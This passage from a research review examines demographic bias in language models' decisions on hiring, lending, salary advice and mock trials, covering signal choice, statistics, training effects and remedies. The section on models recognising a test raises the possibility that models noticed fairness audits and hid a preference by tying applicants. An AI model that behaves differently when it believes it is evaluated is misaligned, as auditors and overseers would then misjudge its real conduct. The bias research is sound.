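An audit by age finds no gap, and neither does an audit by sex. But older women get 20 fewer callbacks than older men, and so do younger men compared with younger women. The two differences cancel out in the averages. Statisticians measure such a pattern with an interaction, which asks whether the effect of one attribute depends on the other:

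(older women − older men) − (younger women − younger men) = (40 − 60) − (60 − 40) = −40

If sex had the same effect at every age, the result would be zero. Computer scientists call this kind of hidden gap fairness gerrymandering, a term from Kearns and colleagues that also appears in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas* (2025). The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described the problem in 1989, using a lawsuit by Black women against General Motors. The company could point to the women it employed, who were mostly white, and to its Black workers, who were mostly men.

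In the hiring test by Bone and colleagues, Granite 4 showed no overall gap between men and women before post-training. Among younger applicants, however, the callback rate was 5 points higher for white women than for white men, and 5 points lower for Black women than for Black men. This pattern disappeared after post-training. In post-trained Ernie 4.5, the separate effects of race and sex both round to zero, but the callback rate for young white men was 2 to 3 points lower than for the other three young groups. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 instead put Black men at a particular disadvantage.

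Disadvantages can also add up without interaction. In the combined results for the ten models, older applicants are 5.7 points behind younger ones and men are 3.1 points behind women, so an older man is about 8.8 points behind a younger woman. Auditing each attribute alone would reveal both gaps but understate the difference between these two applicants.

Interactions between attributes are harder to detect than gaps between two groups. A comparison by sex uses two halves of the sample, while a test for an interaction compares four quarters. This doubles the margin of error, so matching the original precision takes four times as many cases. Veldanda found no sign that differences in explanations grow when attributes combine, but tested only 35 pairs. Tamkin and colleagues had 70 prompts for each of 135 combinations of age, gender and race, but estimated only the separate effect of each attribute.

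## How much depends on the way the attribute is signalled and the question is asked?

A language model can describe Black people favourably when a prompt names their race and judge them harshly when only their dialect suggests it. In tests with up to eight signals of the same attribute, the direction of the gap between groups usually depended on the signal. The effect of the question's form is less certain. A large audit from September 2026 found no reliable gap by race or gender in any of three answer formats, although it couldn't rule out small gaps in some cases.

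### How clearly each signal points to a group

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of signal: a stated race or gender, a first name, a dialect and an earlier conversation. They sent three models 14.8 million prompts in which users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone had treated them illegally. The right answer never depended on race or gender.

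The researchers also asked each model to guess the user's race. This table shows how often each model guessed "Black" when the signal pointed to a Black user.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99% | 65% | 99% |
| African American English | 15% | 0% | 10% |
| First name (three lists) | 5–11% | 0% | 9–36% |
| Earlier conversation (two collections) | under 2% | 0% | under 1% |

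Names were poor signals of group membership, even though the researchers had picked those most strongly associated with each group. Audits that rely on names can therefore understate a model's bias. Suppose a model's approval rate is 8 percentage points lower for applicants it takes to be Black, but it recognises only one Black name in eight. A test that states race will find a gap of 8 points, while a test that uses names will find a gap of 1. The mortgage tests by Bowen and colleagues fit this pattern, with an approval gap of 8.5 points for stated race and 1.3 for names.

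The wording itself can evidently change a model's advice, even when the model doesn't identify the user's race. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, but it recommended salaries 8% lower when the same requests were written in that dialect.

A prompt without any signal isn't necessarily neutral either. Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 guessed "White" for nearly all such prompts, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown". In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models to infer who had written 212 everyday questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise. Many models guessed, mostly that the writer was white, male, urban and highly educated, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The prompts asked for a guess, so the results don't show that models guess in ordinary use, but they are a reason to be cautious about studies that treat "race not stated"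 as a neutral baseline.

### Dialect

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar, which many but not all Black Americans speak. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a technique from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers by recordings in different dialects. They gave 12 models tweets such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", together with versions in Standard American English, and asked about the person who had written them. The prompts never mentioned race. For a word x, such as "lazy" or "intelligent", the association with the dialect is the average of

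log(P(x | text in African American English) / P(x | text in Standard American English))

A positive result means that the model links the word more strongly with the dialect.

Dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used Standard American English. Further tests with Appalachian English and noisy text suggested that a general penalty for nonstandard writing could not explain the stereotypes.

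When the prompt named African Americans, the adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with them were all positive, whereas those most strongly associated with the dialect were all negative. A test that only names the group would have missed these negative associations.

No court would decide a case on one tweet, and the averages include small, old models such as GPT-2. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, therefore add useful evidence on newer models. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rated 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers measured the gap as

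d = (mean difference in ratings) / (standard deviation of the differences)

When the models rated each tweet alone, the standard version scored higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. These gaps were mostly small or moderate. For articulation, d was about 0.6 to 0.7. When the models saw both versions together, most gaps grew, and DeepSeek-V3's average d rose by 52%. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show the increase.

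Adding a label naming the dialect widened the side-by-side gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding that models respond more favourably when a prompt is explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues named the group without showing any dialect, while the newer study added a label to dialect text. A model could respond favourably to the words "African American" and still rate a labelled dialect text lower. Ratings of a tweet's articulation are also only indirect evidence of how a model would make decisions about its writer.

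### Writing style and conversation history

Most people don't tell a chatbot their age or race, but their messages may still reveal something about them. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered the questions, which concerned medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries.

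In some of these areas, answers to more than half the questions differed significantly between Black and white users or between women and men. The researchers tested each question separately at the 5% level, so about 5% would appear to differ by chance. A result of 50% is therefore convincing, but the 10% to 20% they found for non-binary users is less so. With thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The largest average gap in recommended salaries was just over $400 a year.

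The conversations differed in subject as well as style, despite the paper's title. In about three fifths of them, the original organisers had told people to discuss their values or something controversial. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, tried to separate subject from style, using the same conversations and 26,521 others. Where salary advice differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between any two groups was $571. The recommended salary for the same jobs could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

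That contrast exaggerates the point somewhat, because it sets a difference between averages against a difference between extreme cases. The researchers also provide a fairer comparison, the average difference between two users' recommended salaries. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

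Two users from the same group who discussed the same topic got salary recommendations nearly $1,500 apart. Discussing different topics added about $180 to that gap, and belonging to different groups added $3 to $14, so most of the variation has some other source. The topics were grouped into only 22 broad categories. In the other collection, where the researchers could distinguish 560 opening questions, a statistical model with topic as its strongest predictor accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama 3.1's salary advice. Conversations about luxury travel were associated with higher recommended salaries, and those about tight budgets or job hunting with lower ones.

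Topic can therefore act as a proxy for demographic attributes. Younger people discussed job hunting more often, which may help explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations in this study. Kearney and colleagues had found lower recommendations for older people, although they used many of the same conversations with different models. Topic explains only part of the group differences, since adding it to the statistical model reduced the influence of the demographic attributes by about 14%.

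Another way to isolate style is to keep the facts and rewrite the text. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models rewrite complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles, combining two ages, two levels of education, three social classes and three types of place. Three AI systems then decided whether each complaint deserved money, some other remedy or nothing. On 1,000 complaints reserved for the final test, every gap between groups in the share receiving money was below half a percentage point. Styles associated with older, better-educated and higher-class people did slightly better, and place made no detectable difference.

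Individual decisions were much less stable than the group averages. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases, depending on the system. One AI auditor judged that the rewriting had changed a relevant fact in 3.3% of cases, and another put the figure at 11.7%. Most of the instability remained after Priest removed the rewrites that either auditor had flagged. Deliberate changes to relevant facts had an effect at least 49 times as large as the widest gap between styles, so the systems weren't simply ignoring the complaints.

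### When signals of the same attribute disagree

Tonneau and colleagues measured bias as the average outcome for one group divided by the average for the other. The average is the share of "yes" answers for yes-or-no questions and the average recommended amount for salaries. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The table gives the lowest and highest ratios that any signal produced.

| | Black / white | Women / men |
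|---|---|---|
| See a doctor, GPT-5.2 | 0.993–1.077 | 0.985–1.001 |
| See a doctor, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983–1.025 | 0.977–1.007 |
| See a doctor, OLMo 2 7B | 1.001–1.075 | 0.994–1.007 |
| Legal advice, GPT-5.2 | 0.959–1.024 | 0.989–1.019 |
| Legal advice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.950–1.000 | 0.990–1.032 |
| Legal advice, OLMo 2 7B | 0.984–1.063 | 1.003–1.046 |
| Salary, GPT-5.2 | 0.999–1.018 | 0.999–1.007 |
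| Salary, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994–1.015 | 0.976–1.007 |
| Salary, OLMo 2 7B | 0.920–1.006 | 0.976–1.004 |

In eight of the nine rows for race and eight of the nine for gender, at least two signals gave clearly opposite results. An auditor could therefore have reported a bias against a group or in its favour, depending on which signal they used.

A single signal disagreed with the majority of signals for the same model and task in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The researchers conclude that an audit with one signal would misstate the direction of the gap that often. This slightly overstates the result, because their count includes signals that showed no difference where the majority showed one, and the majority isn't necessarily right.

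These results weaken any ranking of attributes. The range of ratios is wider for race than for gender in eight of the nine rows, but this may not mean that race matters more, because the tests for race included dialect, which has no counterpart for gender. The results for dialect also differed most often from those for the other signals, so leaving it out could change the ranking without any change in the models.

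A similar problem arises when a study signals each attribute differently. In the hiring tests by Bone and colleagues, age had a larger average effect than race. But a graduation year shows roughly how old an applicant is, while a name may be a weak signal of race, so the ranking may partly reflect the strength of the signals. It can still be useful to an employer whose applicants' résumés contain exactly those signals, but it doesn't show which attribute would matter more if both were signalled equally clearly.

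### Does the answer format reverse the bias?

Some audits ask the model to rate one applicant at a time, and others ask it to rank several. In FairFund-Bench, a 2026 test involving charitable aid, Martin Lukk found that models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but put some of them at a disadvantage when ranking them together. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the same happens in hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need urgent care).

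They sent 40,726 requests to five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. For each domain, they combined 12 profiles with 40 names that signalled race and gender, making 480 applications. The models rated each application from 1 to 5 and separately gave a yes-or-no decision. They also ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed. In the most informative sets, the four applications differed in quality, and across these sets each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position.

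The researchers planned 36 comparisons in advance: three domains, three formats, and four groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants compared with white ones, and women compared with men). With so many comparisons, some will look significant by accident. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be

1 − 0.95³⁶ = 84%

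The team therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with 0.05 × k / 36. For just one result to count as significant, its p-value must be at most about 0.0014. None of the 36 results was significant after the correction.

In hiring, applications with Black names still scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names, and in lending 0.045 points higher. The lending result has a p-value between 0.002 and 0.003, judging by its standard error, so it would have counted as significant in a study that made only this comparison. Both differences are in the same direction as the one in the aid study but about half as large. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 points against Black names, well within the range of chance.

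The predicted reversal between rating and ranking did not appear for any group in any domain. However, the models could give tied ranks, so this is weaker evidence against a reversal in audits that don't allow ties. Rozado's hiring test, for example, made models choose between two candidates and found a clear preference for women.

The study also shows how a flaw in test design can produce a misleading result. In an extra check, rewording the instructions seemed to create a gap of 0.32 rating points against Black names. The researchers then found that their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the wording was −0.01.

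### How much a null result can rule out

How much a null result means depends on the study's power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For an 80% chance at the usual 5% level,

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard error

An equivalence test goes further, by asking whether the data rule out an effect of a particular size. The researcher chooses a margin in advance and calculates

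bound = size of the estimate + 1.645 × standard error

If the bound is below the margin, an effect as large as the margin is unlikely. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the aid study, using its advantage of 0.090 rating points for Black claimants and its penalty of 0.067 ranking positions for Asian claimants.

| | Smallest detectable effect | Margin | Effect of that size ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
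| Rating, hiring | 0.064 points | 0.090 | yes |
| Rating, lending | 0.042 points | 0.090 | yes |
| Rating, triage | 0.026 points | 0.090 | yes |
| Ranking, hiring, original data | 0.251 positions | 0.067 | no |
| Ranking, hiring, with extra data | 0.074 positions | 0.067 | yes |
| Ranking, lending | 0.132 positions | 0.067 | no |
| Ranking, triage | 0.232 positions | 0.067 | no |

The original hiring rankings were too imprecise, so the team collected 3,000 more. The combined estimate was 0.008 positions with a standard error of 0.027, which gives a bound of 0.052. The team discloses that it decided to collect more rankings after seeing the first result, but it fixed the margin before collecting the new data. The published test covers only Black names, although the margin comes from a penalty for Asian names. In lending and triage, there could still be a ranking penalty as large as the one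 in the aid study.

The margins also don't mark where a bias becomes harmless. A shift of 0.052 positions would mean an applicant drops one place in about one of every 19 rankings. That might be tolerable in a small office but serious in a system that screens millions of people.

The researchers also tested whether the analysis could find disparities of known size that they had planted in the triage rankings. When they planted gaps of 0.25 and 0.50 positions, the analysis recovered 0.19 and 0.48. For planted gaps of 0.05 and 0.10, it recovered 0.03 and 0.08, but the margins of error were too wide to distinguish either from zero. The method would therefore detect a large bias, but not one of the size in dispute.

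### The effect of being listed first

In the rankings of applications that differed in quality, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions on average. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender on the rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran do not call the position effect reliably larger, because the difference could be due to chance.

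As in Rozado's hiring test, balancing the order keeps this effect from distorting the audit's comparison between groups, but it can still affect decisions in real use. If an employer always lists applicants alphabetically, for example, some ethnic groups may appear near the top more often because of their surnames.

The order of the possible answers can also matter. One system Priest tested gives a probability for each of three remedies. Reversing the order of the remedies in the prompt moved about 6% of the probability from one remedy to another, compared with 2% when the system scored the same prompt twice.

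### When a model recognises the test

Four applications that are identical except for names from four racial groups look like a test of bias, and models may behave differently if they detect the test. To check whether they detect it, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model the request it had received earlier in a new session and asked what the request had been for. They asked this both as an open question and with a list of possible answers that included a fairness test.

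| Set of four applications | Called a fairness test, open question | Called a fairness test, from a list | Ranked as tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, names of four races | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Different quality, names of four races | 2% | 70% | 0% |
| Different quality, names of one race and gender | 5% | 74% | 0% |

Models were much more likely to report a fairness test when given the list, even when the set contained no racial contrast. The open question is therefore the better guide to what a model would notice on its own. However, because it comes after the ranking, it can't show whether the model considered the possibility of a test while ranking.

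The models may have tied the applicants because they noticed a test and hid a preference, or because the instructions allowed ties for applicants of equal priority. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, which fits the second explanation. But every set of identical applications was easy to recognise as a test, so the experiment can't separate the two. Whichever is right, the ties are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, where two applicants almost never submit the same text and a model has to weigh real differences between them.

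Audits that show one application at a time, as Gao and colleagues did in hiring, seem less exposed to this problem. After seeing a single application, the models almost never described the task as a fairness test when asked the open question.

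## What in a model's training makes an attribute matter?

A model can learn to treat groups differently because its training text records real differences between them and contains stereotypes that go beyond those differences. Post-training then changes how the model responds to the groups. In ten comparisons of hiring models before and after post-training, small advantages for women and Black applicants grew about fivefold. There is less evidence on age, but in the one model family that researchers followed stage by stage, post-training increased the disadvantage for older applicants.

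### Where a regularity ends and a stereotype begins

Language models learn which words tend to appear together. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* describes how words for women appear more often near words about nursing, and how African-American names appear more often near negative words than European-American names do. The first pattern partly reflects the fact that most nurses are women. The second reflects how people write and isn't reliable evidence about the people who have those names. A model trained to predict text learns both patterns in the same way.

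Separating the two in a model's decisions requires real outcomes. For a person with record X, the largest reaction to sex that the facts could justify is

r(X) = P(Y = 1 | X, A = f) − P(Y = 1 | X, A = m)

where Y is the outcome and A the person's sex. If changing only the sex moves a model's score by more than r(X), the rest is excess. In the Adult records r(X) must be small for most people, because Rudoler and colleagues found that sex adds almost no information about income once the other entries are known. Hiring audits with invented applicants have no Y, so they can't make this separation.

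The possible sources lead to different predictions:

| | Race and gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Regularities alone | Income gaps match the recorded ones; little effect on identical applications | Higher predicted incomes in mid-career than at 25 |
| Stereotypes | Income gaps exceed the recorded ones; White and male applicants do better | Younger applicants do better |
| Post-training against visible bias | Gaps shrink or reverse, mainly where the prompt makes the group obvious | The same, if the training covers age |

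Income prediction fits the second row. Ordinary classifiers, which learn only from the table, produce gaps close to the recorded ones, while language models produce wider gaps. Overconfidence is another possible explanation, because it can widen the difference between two groups' average scores without any stereotype. Cruz and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B ranked people by income equally well before and after post-training, but its average confidence went from 7 points too low to 22 points too high. However, overconfidence can't easily explain a wider gap in yes-or-no predictions, because raising a score from 60% to 95% leaves the answer at "yes". Stereotypes therefore remain a likely part of the explanation for those predictions.

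### Passing an explicit test and failing an indirect one

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, began with tests that GPT-4 passed. In one, GPT-4 was asked which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, hadn't worked hard enough to keep a job. When the text didn't contain the answer, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

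The team then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. Their version gives the model a list of words and asks it to write one of two group labels, such as "black" or "white", after each. The score is

bias = (share of the first label's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of the second label's words that fit it) − 1

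The score is 0 when there is no pattern and 1 when every word follows the stereotype. In one answer, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", for a score of 1. In another, it gave girls five humanities subjects and two sciences, and boys the reverse, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

Across 33,600 prompts, eight post-trained models showed a bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. Bai and colleagues ranked the categories by t-value, with race first, followed by gender, health and religion. But t-values grow with the number of prompts, and race had nine stereotypes while gender had four. If each stereotype had the same number of prompts and the biases were equally strong and equally variable, the t-value for race would still be √(9/4) = 1.5 times as high. Age, which they counted under health, showed a stronger bias than mental illness or weight.

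*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* repeated the test in a medical setting and reported average scores, which don't have this problem. Race again had the highest score, at 0.61, followed by socioeconomic status at 0.56 and gender at 0.40. Larger models tended to score higher in both studies.

Bai and colleagues tested decisions as well as word lists, because bias in a word list doesn't by itself affect who gets a job. For example, a model might write short profiles of Julia and Ben, then choose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The published test statistic implies that about 61% of the decisions followed the stereotype, where 50% would be neutral. Much of the bias disappeared when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. It answered yes to women studying science 91% of the time and to women studying humanities 100% of the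 time.

The two kinds of bias were also related. In GPT-4, a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.7, which would raise an even chance to 73%. However, the model completed both tasks in the same prompt, so the word list it had just written may have influenced the decision.

All eight models had already gone through post-training, so the study can't show whether post-training left the associations in place or strengthened them. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. The researchers asked the model either to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", or to say whether it agreed with such a pairing.

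| Share of answers biased against "black" | Before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a stated association | 50% | 8% |
| Pairing the words | 64% | 91% |

A neutral score on the pairing task is 50%, so post-training nearly eliminated the open bias and increased the indirect one. But when the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model's score fell to 38.5%, which favours Black names. When they stated that the words were colours, the score was 93.6%, almost the same as with no explanation.

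Sun and colleagues conclude that the post-trained model treats "black" in these lists as a colour, so the safeguards it learned for race don't apply. Tests on the internal workings of a smaller Llama 3 model support this. The result also weakens Bai and colleagues' most striking finding, that racial bias was strongest with the word "black" and weaker with names. If a model reads the word as a colour, pairing it with "agony" is poor evidence of how the model would treat a Black applicant.

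### Equal approvals, different representations

A model can also approve two groups at the same rate while processing their applications differently. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, looked for this in mortgage decisions. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications with the same income, credit score, loan and county, but with a typically Black name on one and a typically White name on the other. Google's Gemma 3 12B approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. Only 22 pairs got different answers, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one. With so few differing pairs, a true gap much above half a percentage point is unlikely.

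Gemma 3 processes a prompt through 48 layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called representations, and passes them to the next. At each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann took the representation at the last position in the prompt, where the decision emerges, and subtracted the average for White names from the average for Black names. The length of this difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last.

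The researchers describe this as the model amplifying the signal of race, but much of the growth may have occurred because the representations themselves grew. The difference was only about 1% of their size both in the middle of the model and near the end, so between those points it mostly grew in proportion to them.

A difference inside the model may have no effect on decisions, so the researchers tested it by steering. They added a multiple of the average difference to one applicant's representation and let the remaining layers finish the calculation:

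new representation = old representation + α × (Black average − White average)

A negative α pushes towards the White average instead. At α = 40, a push towards the Black average in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of Gemma's approvals of applicants with White names into rejections. A push towards the White average had far less effect on approved applicants with Black names, and neither push turned many rejections into approvals.

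Those results show that the model can use the difference, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary applications, because the strongest push was 40 times the average difference and actually changing the name moves the representation by only about one. Pushing along differences between names of the same race had much less effect, which suggests that race matters, not just any change of name. But those differences were also smaller, so a stricter check would be a push in a random direction that is as long as the race push.

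Qwen2.5 14B also approved both groups about equally, but steering changed its decisions mostly for applicants with Black names, the opposite of Gemma, and worked in later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering made the answers incoherent before it reliably changed any decisions. The difference between Gemma and Qwen suggests that details of each model's training matter, because if all three models had absorbed the same association between race and credit risk from similar text, the direction should have been the same in both. The study can't identify which details matter. The version of Gemma from before post-training approved every application, so there was nothing to compare.

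### Changing race and gender inside the model

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses steering to audit models. The method removes any explicit mention of gender or race from the prompt, finds a direction in the model's representations that corresponds to the attribute, and removes the record's existing signal along that direction. It then shifts each record in steps from one end of the direction to the other, for instance from masculine to feminine, and measures how steeply the decision changes.

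Both this method and ordinary attribute-swap tests found little bias on university admissions and medical exam questions. Their results differed most on a mock trial based on the dialect experiment by Hofmann and colleagues. The table gives the effect on convictions in percentage points. A plus sign means more convictions for Black defendants.

| | Dialect changed in the prompt | Race stated in the prompt | Race changed inside the model |
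|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 |
| Saul 7B, a legal model | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 |

An auditor would conclude that all four models strongly favour Black defendants after stating the defendant's race in the prompt, but would conclude the opposite after changing the models' internal representation of race. Post-training could produce this pattern if it taught the models to be lenient when race is obvious without removing older associations. The last column isn't on the same scale as the others, because it measures the change from a neutral point to one extreme. The researchers also derived the direction for race from texts in two dialects, so it may include informal grammar as well as race. A second direction, derived from texts that people wrote as members of different racial groups, gave effects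 with the same sign but reduced Saul's from 19.7 to 4.6.

For gender, Cyberey and colleagues checked the internal result against another prompt test. They used 1,000 German credit records to measure how much more often a model classified women than men as bad credit risks.

| | Gender stated | Strongly gendered first names | Gender changed inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
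| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B, a finance model | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

The results from names, like those from the internal audit, show that all four models rate women as better risks. In three models, the name results are closer to the audit's estimate than the results from stated gender are. This is good evidence that the internal method can find a bias that a standard swap test misses. However, the method measures sensitivity, and an employer or lender also needs to know what happens to real applications.

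### Did post-training reverse the gaps?

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused later models to reverse GPT-3.5's preference for White and male names. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) also detected 22 gender biases across six models, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities. The paper calls overcorrection a possible explanation and notes that a clean test would compare a model before and after post-training, with everything else the same.

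OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback, so it can't serve as the "before" model in that comparison. If its preference for White names is typical of models of its time, the later change must have come from a different kind of post-training or from something else that changed between the models.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) made the before-and-after comparison with ten matched pairs of models. They invented candidates for 177 US occupations and stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status in the profile. The first two columns below follow from the changes they report, and the last comes from experiments with human employers.

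| Chance of selection compared with an otherwise identical candidate | Before post-training | After | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Black, compared with White | +2% | +10% | −32% |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | −3% | −8% | −41% |

The models already slightly favored women and Black candidates before post-training, which clearly increased those advantages. The early leanings may mean little, because the models hardly responded to qualifications either. After post-training, qualifications counted 3.4 to 4.5 times as much as before. Gender and race counted about five times as much, so a large part of their growth came with a general increase in sensitivity to the profile. The penalty for disability grew only 2.5 times, so disability became less important relative to qualifications.

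Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish all its training data. Among 110,295 examples about safety, 5.8% mentioned gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. Examples that argued for a group's equality were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. These counts fit the results, but three attributes are too few to establish that the number of examples causes the difference.

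Other studies suggest that post-training adds a preference on top of the old associations instead of erasing them. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) tracked Olmo 3 through training and found that post-training made it assign female gender more often across occupations, while stereotypes about which jobs women do persisted. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the data for the first stage of post-training, too little to account for the shift. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) studied a small earlier model, OLMo 2 1B, using a standard stereotype score where 50% is neutral. The score was 59.1% after that first stage and 59.4% near the end of the later stages, and the score for age didn't change.

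The effect of post-training also depends on the task. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models without post-training favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained ones did. By contrast, *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that models shown pictures of workers whose gender was unclear tended to call them male, even in jobs that the models' internal representations linked with women. This imbalance existed before post-training, and post-training made it stronger.

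### Why age may be different

Wang and colleagues didn't test age, so the best evidence comes from Bone and colleagues, who repeated their hiring test on Olmo 3 at four points in its training. The gap against older applicants widened by about 5 percentage points during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It hardly changed in the two later stages, which reward preferred answers and answers that a program can check. Post-training therefore made this model's age gap worse, rather than just helping less with age than with race and gender.

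One explanation is that post-training data contain fewer examples about age discrimination, as Wang and colleagues found for disability, but none of these studies reports a comparable count for age. Another explanation is that Bone and colleagues signalled age through graduation years, which models may treat less cautiously than a stated age. That would resemble the results for dialect and fit the finding that models defend older workers when asked for an opinion.

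The age gap could also be a side effect of Olmo 3 learning to penalise slow career progress rather than age. The training stage that widened the gap also made the model respond more to qualifications, which explained 4 percentage points more of the variation in its choices than before.

An experiment could distinguish these explanations by post-training the same base model with and without examples about age discrimination, then testing each version with stated ages and with graduation years. If too few examples are the cause, adding them should narrow the gap. If the cause is how age is indicated, the gap should be small for stated ages and large for graduation years. If the model is responding to career progress, the gap should shrink when a later start or a career break explains an older applicant's position. The existing comparisons cover finished models and their checkpoints, and none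 changes the training data for one attribute while keeping the rest the same.

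## What reduces the gaps, and for which attributes?

Telling a model to be fair can nearly close the gap between groups when the prompt states a person's race or sex, but it is much less reliable when the prompt reveals them only through a proxy. In the largest comparison of remedies, older statistical methods applied to ordinary classifiers left smaller gaps and kept more accuracy than remedies for language models did. Most of this evidence concerns sex and race, and far fewer tests cover age.

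Remedies also differ in what they target. Instructions and changes to a model's internal representations mostly address how the model responds to the attribute, while chosen examples and adjusted outputs mostly address the difference in outcomes, which can remain even if the model ignores the attribute.

### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence or two to the prompt. Tamkin and colleagues tried ten additions on the 70 kinds of decision they put to Claude 2. In some, they told the model not to discriminate or stated that discrimination was illegal. In others, they asked it to think aloud about avoiding bias before answering. In the longest, they said that the full profile was visible only because of a technical quirk and asked the model to decide as if the protected characteristics had been removed.

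That request and the warning about illegality worked best. Each lowered the average discrimination score to about 0.15 in log-odds, which would move a 50% chance to about 54%. The average covers age, gender and race, so the same few sentences reduced Claude 2's bias both in favor of women and minorities and against older people.

Any loss of accuracy is unknown because these questions have no right answers. The researchers instead compared the model's answers with and without the addition and found a correlation of about 0.92. This rules out closing a gap by simply giving everyone the same answer. But the correlation would be just as high if the model became stricter or more lenient with everybody.

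Bowen and colleagues had similar success with mortgages. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to make unbiased decisions, the approval gap between Black and white applicants disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank by about 60%. Christian and Mazor asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to ignore race and gender on their version of Tamkin's questions, but this did not remove the bias and sometimes increased it. It worked better to let a model consult a copy of itself that had seen only the record with race and gender redacted.

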